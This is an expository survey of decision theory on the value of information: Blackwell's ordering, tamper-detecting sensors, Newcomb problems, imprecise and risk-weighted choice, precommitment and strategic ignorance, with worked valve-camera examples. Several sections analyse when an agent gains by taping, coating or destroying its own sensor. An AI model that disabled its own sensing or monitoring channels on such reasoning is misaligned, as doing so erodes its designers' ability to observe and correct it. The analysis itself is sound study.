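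A garbled channel is never worth more than the original. As *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, an agent with the clean camera could reverse the reports itself and then decide as it would have with the ordinary camera, so it can always do at least as well. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if O₂ is not a garbling of O₁, then O₂ is worth more in some decision problem. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states that one channel is a garbling of another exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any losses, values the other at least as highly.

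Good's theorem compares making a free observation with not making it. Blackwell's ordering compares one channel with another, and it includes Good's comparison because a blank screen is a garbling of every channel. Using this ordering, the engineer can approve cleaning the lens before anyone has decided what the camera is for, provided that cleaning is free and has no other effects.

Many pairs of channels are not ordered at all. Compare a cautious camera, which never misses a fault but calls 30% of safe valves faulty, with a lenient one, which never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of faults. Neither is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on how bad it is to open a faulty valve:

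| Camera | Average information about the valve | Value if opening a faulty valve is worth −50 | Value if it is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.28 bits | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Lenient | 0.41 bits | 5 | 6.8 |

The lenient camera removes more uncertainty on average, but the cautious one is worth more at the original penalty. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* argues that, in general, the amount of information matters less than how much of it is relevant to the decision. An agent that chose sensors only by the amount of information they provide would sometimes choose the less valuable one.

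### Finding useful observations in a diagram

Before calculating anything, an agent or its designer can use a causal influence diagram to rule out observations that could not help. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact test for problems with a single decision. Observing a variable X can help only if the decision does not affect X and if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, X could still carry information about some utility that the decision affects.

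Checking the second condition means tracing the paths between X and the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path carries information through a variable unless the agent has observed that variable, in which case the path is blocked. The exception is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, where the path is blocked until the agent observes that variable or one of its effects.

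In the paper's example, a program uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how much someone should eat. The step count is useful because it is evidence of physical activity, which affects how much the person should eat. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count is useless, because it is related to physical activity only through the step count, which the program already has.

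In the valve problem, two arrows meet at the report, because the condition of the lens and the condition of the valve both affect it. If the agent can't see the report, it can't learn anything about the valve from the lens. Once it sees the report, it can, because a "safe" reading is weaker evidence if the lens may be taped. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody else has taped the picture over the lens. The camera is then worth 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.38. If the agent can check the lens, it leaves the valve shut whenever it finds tape, which raises the camera's worth to 0.9 × 6.2 = 5.58, so the check is worth 0.2.

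Like the earlier rules for reading these diagrams, the test can only rule variables out. It also applies only to observing a variable, not to controlling it. Everitt and colleagues point out that dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the program could benefit from knowing about them, but dirtying the clothes some other way would not make anyone fitter.

### Pricing a sensor for tampering

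A textbook example by David Poole and Alan Mackworth shows how much a device that detects tampering with another sensor is worth. In *Belief Networks*, an agent is trying to tell whether a building is on fire. The probability of a fire is 0.01, and the probability that somebody has tampered with the alarm is 0.02. If nobody has tampered with it, the alarm nearly always sounds in a fire. Tampering lowers that chance to 50% and gives the alarm an 85% chance of sounding when there is no fire. The agent does not hear the alarm, but gets an unreliable report from someone called Sam about whether people are leaving the building.

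*Sequential Decisions* adds two choices: whether to check for smoke and whether to call the fire department. Checking lowers utility by 20, calling lowers it by 200, and failing to call when there is a fire lowers it by 5,000. A report from Sam raises the probability of fire to 0.23 and the probability of tampering to 0.40. The best policy is to check for smoke whenever there is a report and to call only if there is smoke, which gives an expected utility of −22.6.

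*The Value of Information and Control* then works out what it would be worth to know about tampering:

| What the agent knows or controls | Expected utility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The original problem | −22.6 | |
| Learns about tampering before deciding whether to call | −21.3 | +1.3 |
| Learns about tampering before deciding whether to check for smoke | −20.9 | +1.7 |
| Decides whether tampering happens | −20.7 | +1.9 |
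| Decides whether there is smoke, without knowing whether there is a fire | −23.2 | −0.6 |

A perfect tamper sensor is worth 1.7, which is the most the agent should give up for a real one. The sensor is valuable because it changes what the agent does. If it finds no tampering, the agent trusts Sam and calls as soon as there is a report, skipping the smoke check, which saves 20. If it finds tampering, the agent checks for smoke whether or not there is a report, since the alarm is now poor evidence either way. Learning about tampering later is worth only 1.3 because the agent has already decided whether to check for smoke.

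Security guards who prevented all tampering would be worth up to 1.9, only slightly more than a detector. The last row is more like the taped lens case. An agent that can make or prevent smoke, but cannot see whether there is a fire, does worse than before because smoke no longer indicates whether there is a fire. The loss of 0.6 is the net value of checking for smoke.

### When a sensor is cheap to destroy

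A sensor that cannot change any decision has no value in this calculation, however accurate it is. The ordinary camera changes what the agent does only if the prior probability that the valve is safe lies between about 0.36 and 0.98. Below this range the agent leaves the valve shut even after a "safe" report, and above it the agent opens the valve even after a "faulty" one. The sealant raised the probability to 0.99, so the agent lost nothing by coating the lens. If it had kept the ordinary camera working, its expected utility would still have been 9.4.

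Accuracy has a similar threshold. For a camera that is right with probability q in either state, opening the valve after a "safe" report is worth 18q − 10, which is positive only if q is above about 0.556. A camera that is right 55% of the time carries some information about the valve, but not enough to make the agent open it.

A small side benefit is then enough to justify destroying the sensor, as it was for Hibbard's agent in a perfectly predictable world. This also holds in a highly uncertain world, as long as nothing the agent could learn from the sensor would change its decisions.

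When an agent has two sensors, each can be nearly worthless as long as the other remains. Suppose the agent has two ordinary cameras whose errors are independent, and it opens the valve only when both report "safe". The pair is worth 6.38. Losing one camera reduces this by only 0.18, but losing both removes all of it. An agent that values each camera on the assumption that the other will stay could agree to give up both, so it has to value the two losses together.

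These values reflect only the uses that the model includes. A camera that doesn't help with today's valve decision may be essential for next week's, or a maintenance crew may rely on it. If the designers want the agent to preserve the camera for those reasons, they have to include the later decisions and the crew's interests in the model.

### Mistakes about the sensor

The agent calculates these prices from its own model of the observation function, which may be wrong. Let Ô be the observation function it believes in and d̂(o) the decision it therefore makes after report o. Ignoring the cost of the action, what it can really expect is

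Σ_o Σ_s P(s) · O(o|s,a) · u(s,d̂(o))

with the true O in place of Ô. For a given set of decisions, the error in the price is proportional to the error in the probabilities. If the agent opens the valve after every "safe" report, each percentage point by which it overestimates the camera's accuracy adds 0.18 to the price.

Suppose dirt has reduced the camera's accuracy to 70%, but the agent still believes it is 90%. The agent expects 6.2 but gets 2.6 on average. It also refuses to give up 3 to have the camera cleaned, because it thinks cleaning is worth 1.8, when it is now worth 5.4. At 50% accuracy, the camera is worth −1 to this agent, so it would do better without one. If the agent has forgotten that the lens is taped, it opens the valve every time and gets −2, while still expecting 6.2.

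These losses are consistent with Good's theorem, which guarantees that looking is worthwhile by the agent's own probabilities, including its beliefs about the sensor. An agent can also lose by misusing a sensor that it describes correctly. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes that for a family of updating rules other than Bayes' rule, there is some decision problem in which a more informative signal lowers the payoff. For example, an agent that counts every report twice will open the valve after a "safe" report from the 55% camera. This is worth −0.1 on average, whereas without the camera the agent would have left the valve shut and got 0.

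Underestimating a sensor is also dangerous. If the agent believes its 90% accurate camera is right only 55% of the time, it values the camera at 0 and ignores it. It would then trade a sensor that could be worth 6.2 for slightly longer battery life.

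## Checking whether free information could lower expected utility

Good's theorem guarantees that a free observation never lowers expected utility, but only for an agent that meets the theorem's assumptions. An agent that violates one of them may calculate that it should give something up to stay ignorant, even if nobody else reacts to what it learns and its preferences never change. This result is sometimes a good reason to stay ignorant and sometimes a sign that the agent's way of deciding is faulty.

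### Choices that are evidence about the state

Act-state independence fails in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor with 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both.

Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given that the agent does the act. Causal decision theory does not let the act change the probability of a state that it cannot affect, such as the contents of the box. If K is a state of this kind, the formulas that Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give for the two theories reduce here to

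V_evidential(A) = Σ P(K|A) · u(K,A)

V_causal(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K,A)

An evidential reasoner that values only money expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking the opaque box alone and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box.

Now suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box first. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it will take both boxes, because doing so gets it $1,000 more whatever it sees. The predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty. The agent expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it does not, so it would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1, and an evidential reasoner pays to avoid this.

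Good's proof relies on an agent always being able to ignore what it sees. An agent that looked and still took only the opaque box would also expect $990,000, but the evidential reasoner knows it would not do this. London and Mohseni cite Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and Skyrms (1984) for the requirement of act-state independence. They credit Teddy Seidenfeld (2009) with identifying violations of this requirement as a separate way the theorem can fail.

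A causal theorist replies that the money is either in the box or not. If the box is full with probability p, a causal reasoner takes both boxes and expects p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 whether or not it looks, so it would pay nothing to avoid looking. *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* supports taking both boxes with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both whatever she saw, so the agent already knows what better-informed advice would be. Evidentialists answer that people who reason as they do usually leave with more money.

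The causal answer depends on when the agent chooses whether to look. Suppose it knows that it will later take one box if it has not seen the contents and both if it has. Causal decision theory then gives these values:

| When the agent chooses whether to look | Value of not looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|
| After the prediction | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| Before the prediction | 990,000 | 11,000 |

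After the prediction, looking is worth $1,000 because it leads the later self to take both boxes. Before the prediction, choosing not to look affects what the predictor puts in the box, so both theories recommend not looking. If the later self would take both boxes whether or not it looked, not looking gains nothing at either time. In that case, a causal reasoner would pay before the prediction for a way to commit itself to taking one box.

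### Rigging a light to soften bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein do not think Optional Newcomb is the best case against evidential decision theory, because the agent pays to prevent a later choice it already considers bad. They describe another case in which no later choice is at stake.

John's captors toss a fair coin in secret. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is green 90% of the time after heads and red 90% of the time after tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

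John sees a red light. If he does not pay, he is 90% confident of tails. If he pays, he is the kind of person who rigs the light, so he may have caused the red himself earlier, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In a version where one round's light is bright and the other's is dim, paying lowers his confidence in tails to 86.7%. An evidential reasoner that cares enough about avoiding torture therefore pays, even though paying does not affect the coin.

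People who pay are tortured just as often as people who do not, so evidentialists cannot defend paying by pointing to better results. John should not pay according to both causal decision theory and functional decision theory. The latter is based on what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output, and it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the evidential rule is defective.

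A defender could question John's probabilities. According to one view of memory loss, he learns from seeing red only that the light is red at least once, and paying then leaves his confidence in tails unchanged. This reply does not apply when the flashes differ in brightness, because no two look alike. A defender could also require that an option still look best once the agent has chosen it, which might stop John from paying. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

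### Probabilities over an infinite list

London and Mohseni credit Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that the theorem can fail when probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events may not sum to the probability that one of them occurs.

Suppose the valve has a serial number that the agent can read for free. If the valve is safe, the number is n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If it is faulty, the agent considers every positive whole number equally likely. Infinitely many equal positive probabilities cannot add up to 1, so each number has probability 0 if the valve is faulty. Whatever number the agent reads, it becomes certain that the valve is safe and opens it. The agent can predict this before reading the number, when it gives the valve a 0.8 chance of being safe and values opening it at −2.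 Leaving the valve shut is worth 0, so the agent would give up as much as 2 units of utility to avoid reading the number.

The problem disappears if the list is finite. If the number on a faulty valve is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000, the agent opens the valve when the number is 9 or less and almost never otherwise. Reading the number is then worth about 7.9, nearly as much as a clean lens. The loss therefore comes from an idealised belief about an infinite list, which isn't needed to model a physical device with a limited number of digits. Theorists such as Bruno de Finetti, who have held that rational probabilities need only be finitely additive, have to accept that an agent with that belief can have a reason to avoid free information. Those who require countable additivity can blame the agent's probabilities instead.

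### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Evidence may also be too weak to support a single probability. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives the example of two defensible evidence reviews that disagree. An agent can then keep a set of probability functions. One rule for choosing with such a set, Γ-maximin, ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.

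Suppose the agent knows that a different valve has exactly a 0.9 chance of being safe, so opening it is worth 60 × 0.9 − 50 = 4. The agent can first look at a light that is supposed to be green for "safe" and red for "faulty". But someone may have wired the light backwards, and the agent knows only that its accuracy is between 10% and 90%. Whichever color the agent sees, the probability that the valve is safe could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.988. This is an example of dilation, where the range of possible probabilities widens whatever the agent observes.

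After either colour, opening the valve could be worth as little as 60 × 0.5 − 50 = −20, so an agent that applies Γ-maximin at this point leaves the valve shut and gets 0. Without the light, it would have opened the valve and expected 4. It would therefore give up as much as 4 to keep the light covered. An agent that had a single probability function and considered correct and reversed wiring equally likely would learn nothing from the light and would still open the valve.

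Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even information relevant to its prediction. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules. They prefer rules that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require it to.

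The loss also depends on when the agent applies its rule. Iskandar defines the value of information as how much the agent gains, judged by its own rule, from being able to choose a plan that says what to do after each report. Under this definition, the light cannot have a negative value, because the agent can choose the plan "open the valve whatever the light shows" and still expect 4. The plan "open only if it is green" could be worth as little as −3.6, so the light is worth 0 to an agent that keeps to its plan. An agent that cannot ignore the light after seeing it still loses 4.

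Γ-maximin can also make information seem unusually valuable. Iskandar considers a choice between two actions, one worth 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other worth the reverse. If the agent had a single probability function, learning the state would be worth at most 1. If it considers every probability possible, each action has a minimum expected utility of −1, so learning the state is worth 2 under Γ-maximin. If it could choose between the actions by tossing a coin, it would guarantee itself an expected utility of 0 without the information, and learning the state would be worth only 1.

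### Observations that overlap

Good's proof also assumes that the agent learns exactly one of several mutually exclusive things. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question this assumption with an example adapted from Timothy Williamson. The hand of an unmarked clock can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and an observer who glances at it can judge its position only to within one step. If it points to 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

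For 60 cents each, she can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd and a bet that pays $1 if it is even. Before looking, she gives each outcome a probability of one half, so she buys neither. If she looks while the hand is at 53, two of the three positions she still considers possible are even, so she bets on "even" and loses 60 cents. She would lose the same amount wherever the hand was, and she knows this beforehand, so she has a good reason not to look.

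The things she might learn overlap. If the position is 52, she learns that it is 51, 52 or 53, and if it is 53, she learns that it is 52, 53 or 54. If she could tell which of these she had learned, she could work out the exact position and would always bet correctly. Ahmed and Salow argue that a theorem is not a platitude if it assumes people can always tell what their evidence is, because that claim about perception is disputed. They accept that the example fails if a glance makes the true position sufficiently likely. She goes wrong at suitable prices only if each neighbouring position has a probability above one quarter.

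An artificial agent can often avoid this problem by updating on the exact reading that its sensor recorded. The possible readings are mutually exclusive, even if each is compatible with several states, and a POMDP treats observations the same way. Ahmed and Salow's observer has no such record, so she can rationally choose not to look even if her decision rule is sound.

### Updating in other ways

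An agent can also depart from Bayesian updating by reacting too much or too little to a signal. An agent that overreacts can do worse with a signal than with none, like the agent that counted every report from the 55% camera twice. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with showing that an agent that underreacts never does worse with a signal than with none.

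More detailed information can still make an underreacting agent do worse. In Whitmeyer's example, an action is worth 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, and doing nothing is worth 0. The two states are equally likely at first, and acting is worthwhile only if the good state's probability is above 0.6.

The agent always moves its belief only halfway from its starting belief to the Bayesian answer. A detailed signal gives Bayesian probabilities of 0, 0.625 and 0.875 for the good state, each a third of the time. A coarser signal merges the two higher results into one, with a probability of 0.75. The payoffs are:

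| Signal | What a Bayesian gets | What the agent gets | What the agent expects by its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 | 4.58 | 1.46 |
| Coarse | 5 | 5 | 0.83 |

After the middle result of the detailed signal, the agent assigns a probability of only 0.5625, so it misses a good opportunity. It still rates the detailed signal above the coarse one, which shows that an agent can prefer more information without using it well.

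Whitmeyer considers updating rules that distort the Bayesian answer in the same way regardless of which signal produced it. When the value of information is judged by the correct probabilities, Bayes' rule is the only one of these for which more information is never worse and is strictly better in some decision problem. When it is judged by the agent's own beliefs, the rules that pass this test are those that multiply the Bayesian answer by a constant and add a fixed amount. The halfway rule is one of them. Whitmeyer also constructs a non-Bayesian rule, outside this class of uniform distortions, that passes even when judged by the correct probabilities, so an agent can obey Blackwell's ordering without being Bayesian.

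Here the updating rule is at fault, but an agent that cannot correct it may still be right to avoid information. If the agent knows it will overreact to what a camera shows, switching the camera off can raise its expected utility, calculated with correct probabilities.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Expected utility theory itself is also open to dispute. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, they prefer the gamble. No assignment of utilities to amounts of money can justify both preferences, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and a payoff shared by both options can't change which one has the higher expected utility. Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953.

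Lara Buchak's theory allows both preferences. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst. It then adds each improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. For outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less, so the worst outcome has more influence. With utility equal to dollars, the gamble in the first choice is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, less than the certain 1,000. In the second choice, the gamble is worth 20 and the alternative is worth 12.1.

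Suppose the agent can find out, before making the first choice, whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so the agent will take it. Otherwise both options pay $1,000. Looking is therefore equivalent to accepting the gamble, and the agent would pay up to $9.90 not to look. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use these lotteries to explain why theories that permit Allais's pattern conflict with Good's theorem.

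The original valve gives a similar result. With r(p) = p², the agent leaves it shut if it has no camera. The value of a camera then depends on its accuracy:

| Accuracy of the camera | Value by expected utility | Value by the risk-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 3.5 | −1.3 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 0 |

The risk-weighted agent ignores the 70% camera. With the 75% camera, a "safe" report raises its confidence that the valve is safe to 0.923, and it then values opening the valve at 1.1. But before looking, it values the plan of opening after a "safe" report at −1.3, because it gives extra weight to the 5% chance that the valve is faulty and the camera reports it as safe. It would therefore cover any camera with an accuracy between about 72% and 79%.

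In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak accepts that avoiding evidence can be rational in such cases, because the risk of misleading evidence may outweigh the possible gains. Buchak also suggested that avoiding it might still be irrational for someone whose aim is accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that even this person has no general duty to look at evidence if risk-weighting is rational and also applies to the pursuit of accuracy.

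In one of their examples, an agent is 65% confident of a claim, and a free observation would move this to 70% or 60% with equal probability. They use an accuracy score that suits an agent with r(p) = p², where 0 is perfect and lower scores are worse. The agent's risk-weighted expected score is −0.455 without the observation and −0.470 with it, so it prefers not to observe. They prove that every smooth r with r(p) < p between 0 and 1 leads to such cases under any accuracy score that meets their conditions. They leave open whether this is a reason to reject risk-weighting or to accept that avoiding evidence can be reasonable.

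In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that risk-weighted agents are rational. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends expected utility and argues that it can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory can. Critics of risk-weighting can also object that someone could charge a risk-weighted agent to keep free information from it. Ahmed and Salow describe several replies, including that the better option was never really available, since the agent knew it would not choose that option after looking. They also note an odd result of expected utility theory. Someone with diminishing utility for money who always refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of winning any sum, however large, or losing $1,000.

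### Deciding before looking

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that does not assume expected utility or exact observations. It says that a rational agent will let its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. The agent can still choose a plan that ignores the answer, such as "leave the valve shut whatever the camera reports", so it keeps every option it had before. Adding plans that use the answer cannot make the best available plan worse. The agent does not have to learn the answer itself, because a controller connected to the camera could carry out the plan.

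With the 75% camera, a risk-weighted agent would set the controller to leave the valve shut and would lose nothing by having the camera. An evidential reasoner that could bind itself to taking only the opaque box would expect $990,000 even if it looked inside. John would commit in advance not to pay, because the chance of tails before he sees any light is one half whether he pays or not.

Keeping to such a plan can require the agent to act against its later judgement. Someone who has bound herself to take one box must leave the $1,000 behind even if she sees that the opaque box is empty. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that theories of "resolute choice", which tell agents to carry out their earlier plans, can restore the rule that one should always look, though "somewhat trivially". An agent that cannot bind itself may have to avoid the observation and lose any other use of the information.

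## Deciding when to blind, filter or distort one's own perception

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song but cannot act on it. Suppose that hearing it is worth 5 to him, a wreck is worth −100, and the ropes lower his utility by 1. He could also put wax in his own ears, or take no precaution:

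| Precaution | Hears the song | Wrecks the ship | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ropes | Yes | No | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Wax | No | No | 0 |
| None | Yes | Yes | 5 − 100 = −95 |

Wax would raise Ulysses' utility by 95 compared with doing nothing, so blocking a sensor can be well worthwhile. Ropes are better still if they hold him and lower his utility by less than 5, because they prevent the harmful action without affecting his hearing. If they break with probability p, their value is 4 − 100p, so wax is better once p exceeds 4%.

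### A later self with different priorities

Good's theorem doesn't justify Ulysses listening unbound, because it assumes that an agent will later choose what is best by its present utilities. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, begins with Ulysses's order to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, then shows how the same conflict arises in ordinary life. At time τ, a person weights the utility of each date t by λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far away the date is. As τ advances, all the weights shift, and yesterday's best plan may no longer be best. Plans stay consistent only if the weight changes by the same factor in every period, so that λ(t − τ) = k^(t−τ), because the relative weights of any two dates then stay the same.

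Strotz says that people who know they will abandon their plans can either precommit, by removing options or arranging a penalty, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. He precommitted by taking his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. He thinks people would precommit more often if they were surer of what they would want and what opportunities they would have. Because they are unsure, they also make sacrifices to keep their options open. Ulysses needs little flexibility because he knows when the danger will come and pass.

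Staying ignorant is a weaker kind of precommitment. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a consumer who cannot commit to later choices and can learn for free how harmful a product is. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, give the example of a nonsmoker who overestimates the health risks of nicotine and avoids better information because it might tempt her to start.

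Some made-up numbers show why she might be right. Suppose she gives anything in the future half the weight she would give it now. Smoking tomorrow would give her a pleasure of 6 and, much later, a harm of 8 or 20, which she considers equally likely. Today, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so she would want to smoke only if the harm were below 6. Tomorrow, the pleasure will be immediate but the harm will still count for half, so she will smoke if she expects the harm to be below 12.

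If she learns nothing, she expects a harm of 14 and does not smoke. If she learns the harm is 8, she will smoke, which she values today at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1. If she learns it is 20, she will not smoke. Finding out is therefore worth −0.5 to her today, even though it is free. But if the two harms were 2 and 26, finding out would be worth +1, because she would smoke only if the harm were 2, and she approves of that today. Ignorance helps her only by hiding news that her later self would act on differently than she would today.

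Carrillo and Mariotti show that a consumer of this kind may stop learning once she holds certain beliefs. Whenever she does so in equilibrium, none of her successive selves is worse off than under complete learning, and at least one is better off. In other cases, her selves' interests may conflict. Strotz compares a person over time to a series of different individuals and doubts that any of them has a special claim to decide. He suggests trusting people's decisions about future dates if none of those dates is close. By that standard, the nonsmoker should decide well before anyone offers her a cigarette.

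Information can also weaken motivation. Golman and colleagues report an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner in which people did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each. About 32% of those who could learn their rate in advance chose not to. Those who declined performed as well as people who knew they had the high rate, and better than people who knew they had the low one. When students in Greece learned how they compared with their peers before retaking an exam, the weaker students did 0.3 standard deviations worse than students who had not been told, but the stronger ones did 0.2 better.

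### Other people's reactions

An agent whose preferences never change can still gain from ignorance if other people react to what it knows. In *Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines two parachutists who have landed apart and need to meet, although neither wants to walk. If one announces his position by radio and adds that his transmitter works but his receiver does not, the other has to walk all the way because he cannot make a counteroffer. The broken receiver helps only if the other parachutist believes it is broken. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) likewise says that a party who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, provided the other side knows this.

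An experiment by Poulsen and Roos, which Golman and colleagues describe, separates the effect of ignorance from the effect of being seen to be ignorant. Two players each demand a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. If the second player sees the first demand before choosing, the first player can ask for nearly everything, since the second will do better by taking the small remainder than by getting nothing. If the second player doesn't see it, the two naturally split the money evenly. Over 80% of second players learned with practice not to look when they made that decision publicly, but over 80% looked when they decided in private.

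Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, find the same effect between two competing manufacturers. Suppose the market price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, and the first firm knows this, the first produces 6. The second firm then does best by producing 3, which earns it only 9. Promising to ignore what it sees would not prevent the loss, because once the first firm has produced 6, producing 4 would earn the second firm only 8. If the second firm looked in secret, the first would still produce 4, and looking would do no harm.

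Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost every game allows a small change that gives a player less information but more utility, unless the possible changes are restricted. Taneva and Wiseman, in *Strategic ignorance and information design*, warn that a plan for what other people will see can fail badly if those people can publicly commit to not looking, even when the designer is trying to help them.

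Information can also prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose the weather will give one of two farmers 100 sacks of grain and the other none, with equal chances, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks she ends up with. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50 sacks, for a utility of about 7.1. If a reliable public forecast arrives before they can agree, the lucky farmer will refuse to share, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Each would therefore give up to 25 of her 50 sacks to stop the forecast.

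Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a risk-averse community could pay an expert to keep quiet in this way, which economists now call the Hirshleifer effect. The effect depends on when the information arrives and what people can do with it. A forecast does no damage if it comes after the farmers have agreed to share. If it came before then but helped the lucky farmer grow more, it would have to double her harvest to make up for the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* makes a similar comparison for a whole economy, where public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share the risk.

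A farmer would still want to see the forecast if she could do so secretly. She would share if the news were bad and refuse if it were good, which gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × 7.1 + 0.5 × 10, or about 8.5. In Hirshleifer's own example, people with identical resources trade claims to next year's corn. If only one person has advance knowledge, her expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, and the gain comes entirely from other people. If everybody has it, expected utility stays at 9.54.

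### Limited attention

Good's theorem also assumes that information is free, but reading a report takes time and effort even if the report itself costs nothing. Golman and colleagues cite Christopher Sims and other economists for the theory of rational inattention, which treats attention as a scarce resource to allocate efficiently. A common way to model this is to charge the agent for each bit of information it takes in. The amount is the mutual information between the state s and the report o:

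I = Σ P(s) · O(o|s) · log₂[P(s|o) / P(s)]

The sum runs over all states and reports. The agent then chooses the channel with the highest decision value after subtracting c · I, where c is the utility it loses per bit. In the valve problem, it can compare the clean camera, the ordinary one and the cautious one, which never misses a fault but raises some false alarms:

| Camera | Information | Value if attention is free | Value at 6 per bit | Value at 10 per bit |
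|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.72 bits | 8 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 0.36 bits | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Cautious | 0.28 bits | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

As the penalty for each bit of attention rises, the agent should accept less information. At a penalty of 10 per bit, the cautious camera is best because it saves attention without ever letting a faulty valve through. A filter between a clean camera and the agent would be better than a dirty lens, because it would save the same attention and the agent could switch it off when a later decision needed more detail.

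A good filter selects information by how much it could improve a decision, but people often select it by how pleasant it is. Golman and colleagues describe experiments by Brock and Balloun in which listeners could press a button to remove static from recorded speeches. Smokers were more eager to clear up a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than one that supported it, while the opposite was true of nonsmokers. Investors also check their accounts more often after the market has risen. Some log in repeatedly at weekends, when there is nothing new to see, which suggests they are enjoying good news they already have.

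### Procedures that depend on ignorance

Some procedures withhold information from people because it would bias their judgement. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Golman and colleagues recount, people read the materials of a legal case, predicted the judge's ruling for money and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Those who knew which side they would represent before reading the materials made much more biased predictions than those who found out afterwards. They also settled less often, and failing to settle cost both sides money.

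Clinical trials use the same principle. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who is getting the drug. Suppose the drug does nothing, but assessors who know who took it rate those patients half a point higher on a ten-point scale. The measured benefit is then

measured difference = true effect + bias + random error

A larger trial reduces only the random error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a false benefit of half a point is about 1.8 times the typical random error with 100 patients in each group, and about 18 times with 10,000. More data would make the false result look more convincing, whereas blinding removes its cause. Analyzing the results still requires knowing who took the drug, so someone not involved in the ratings keeps the list until the ratings are complete.

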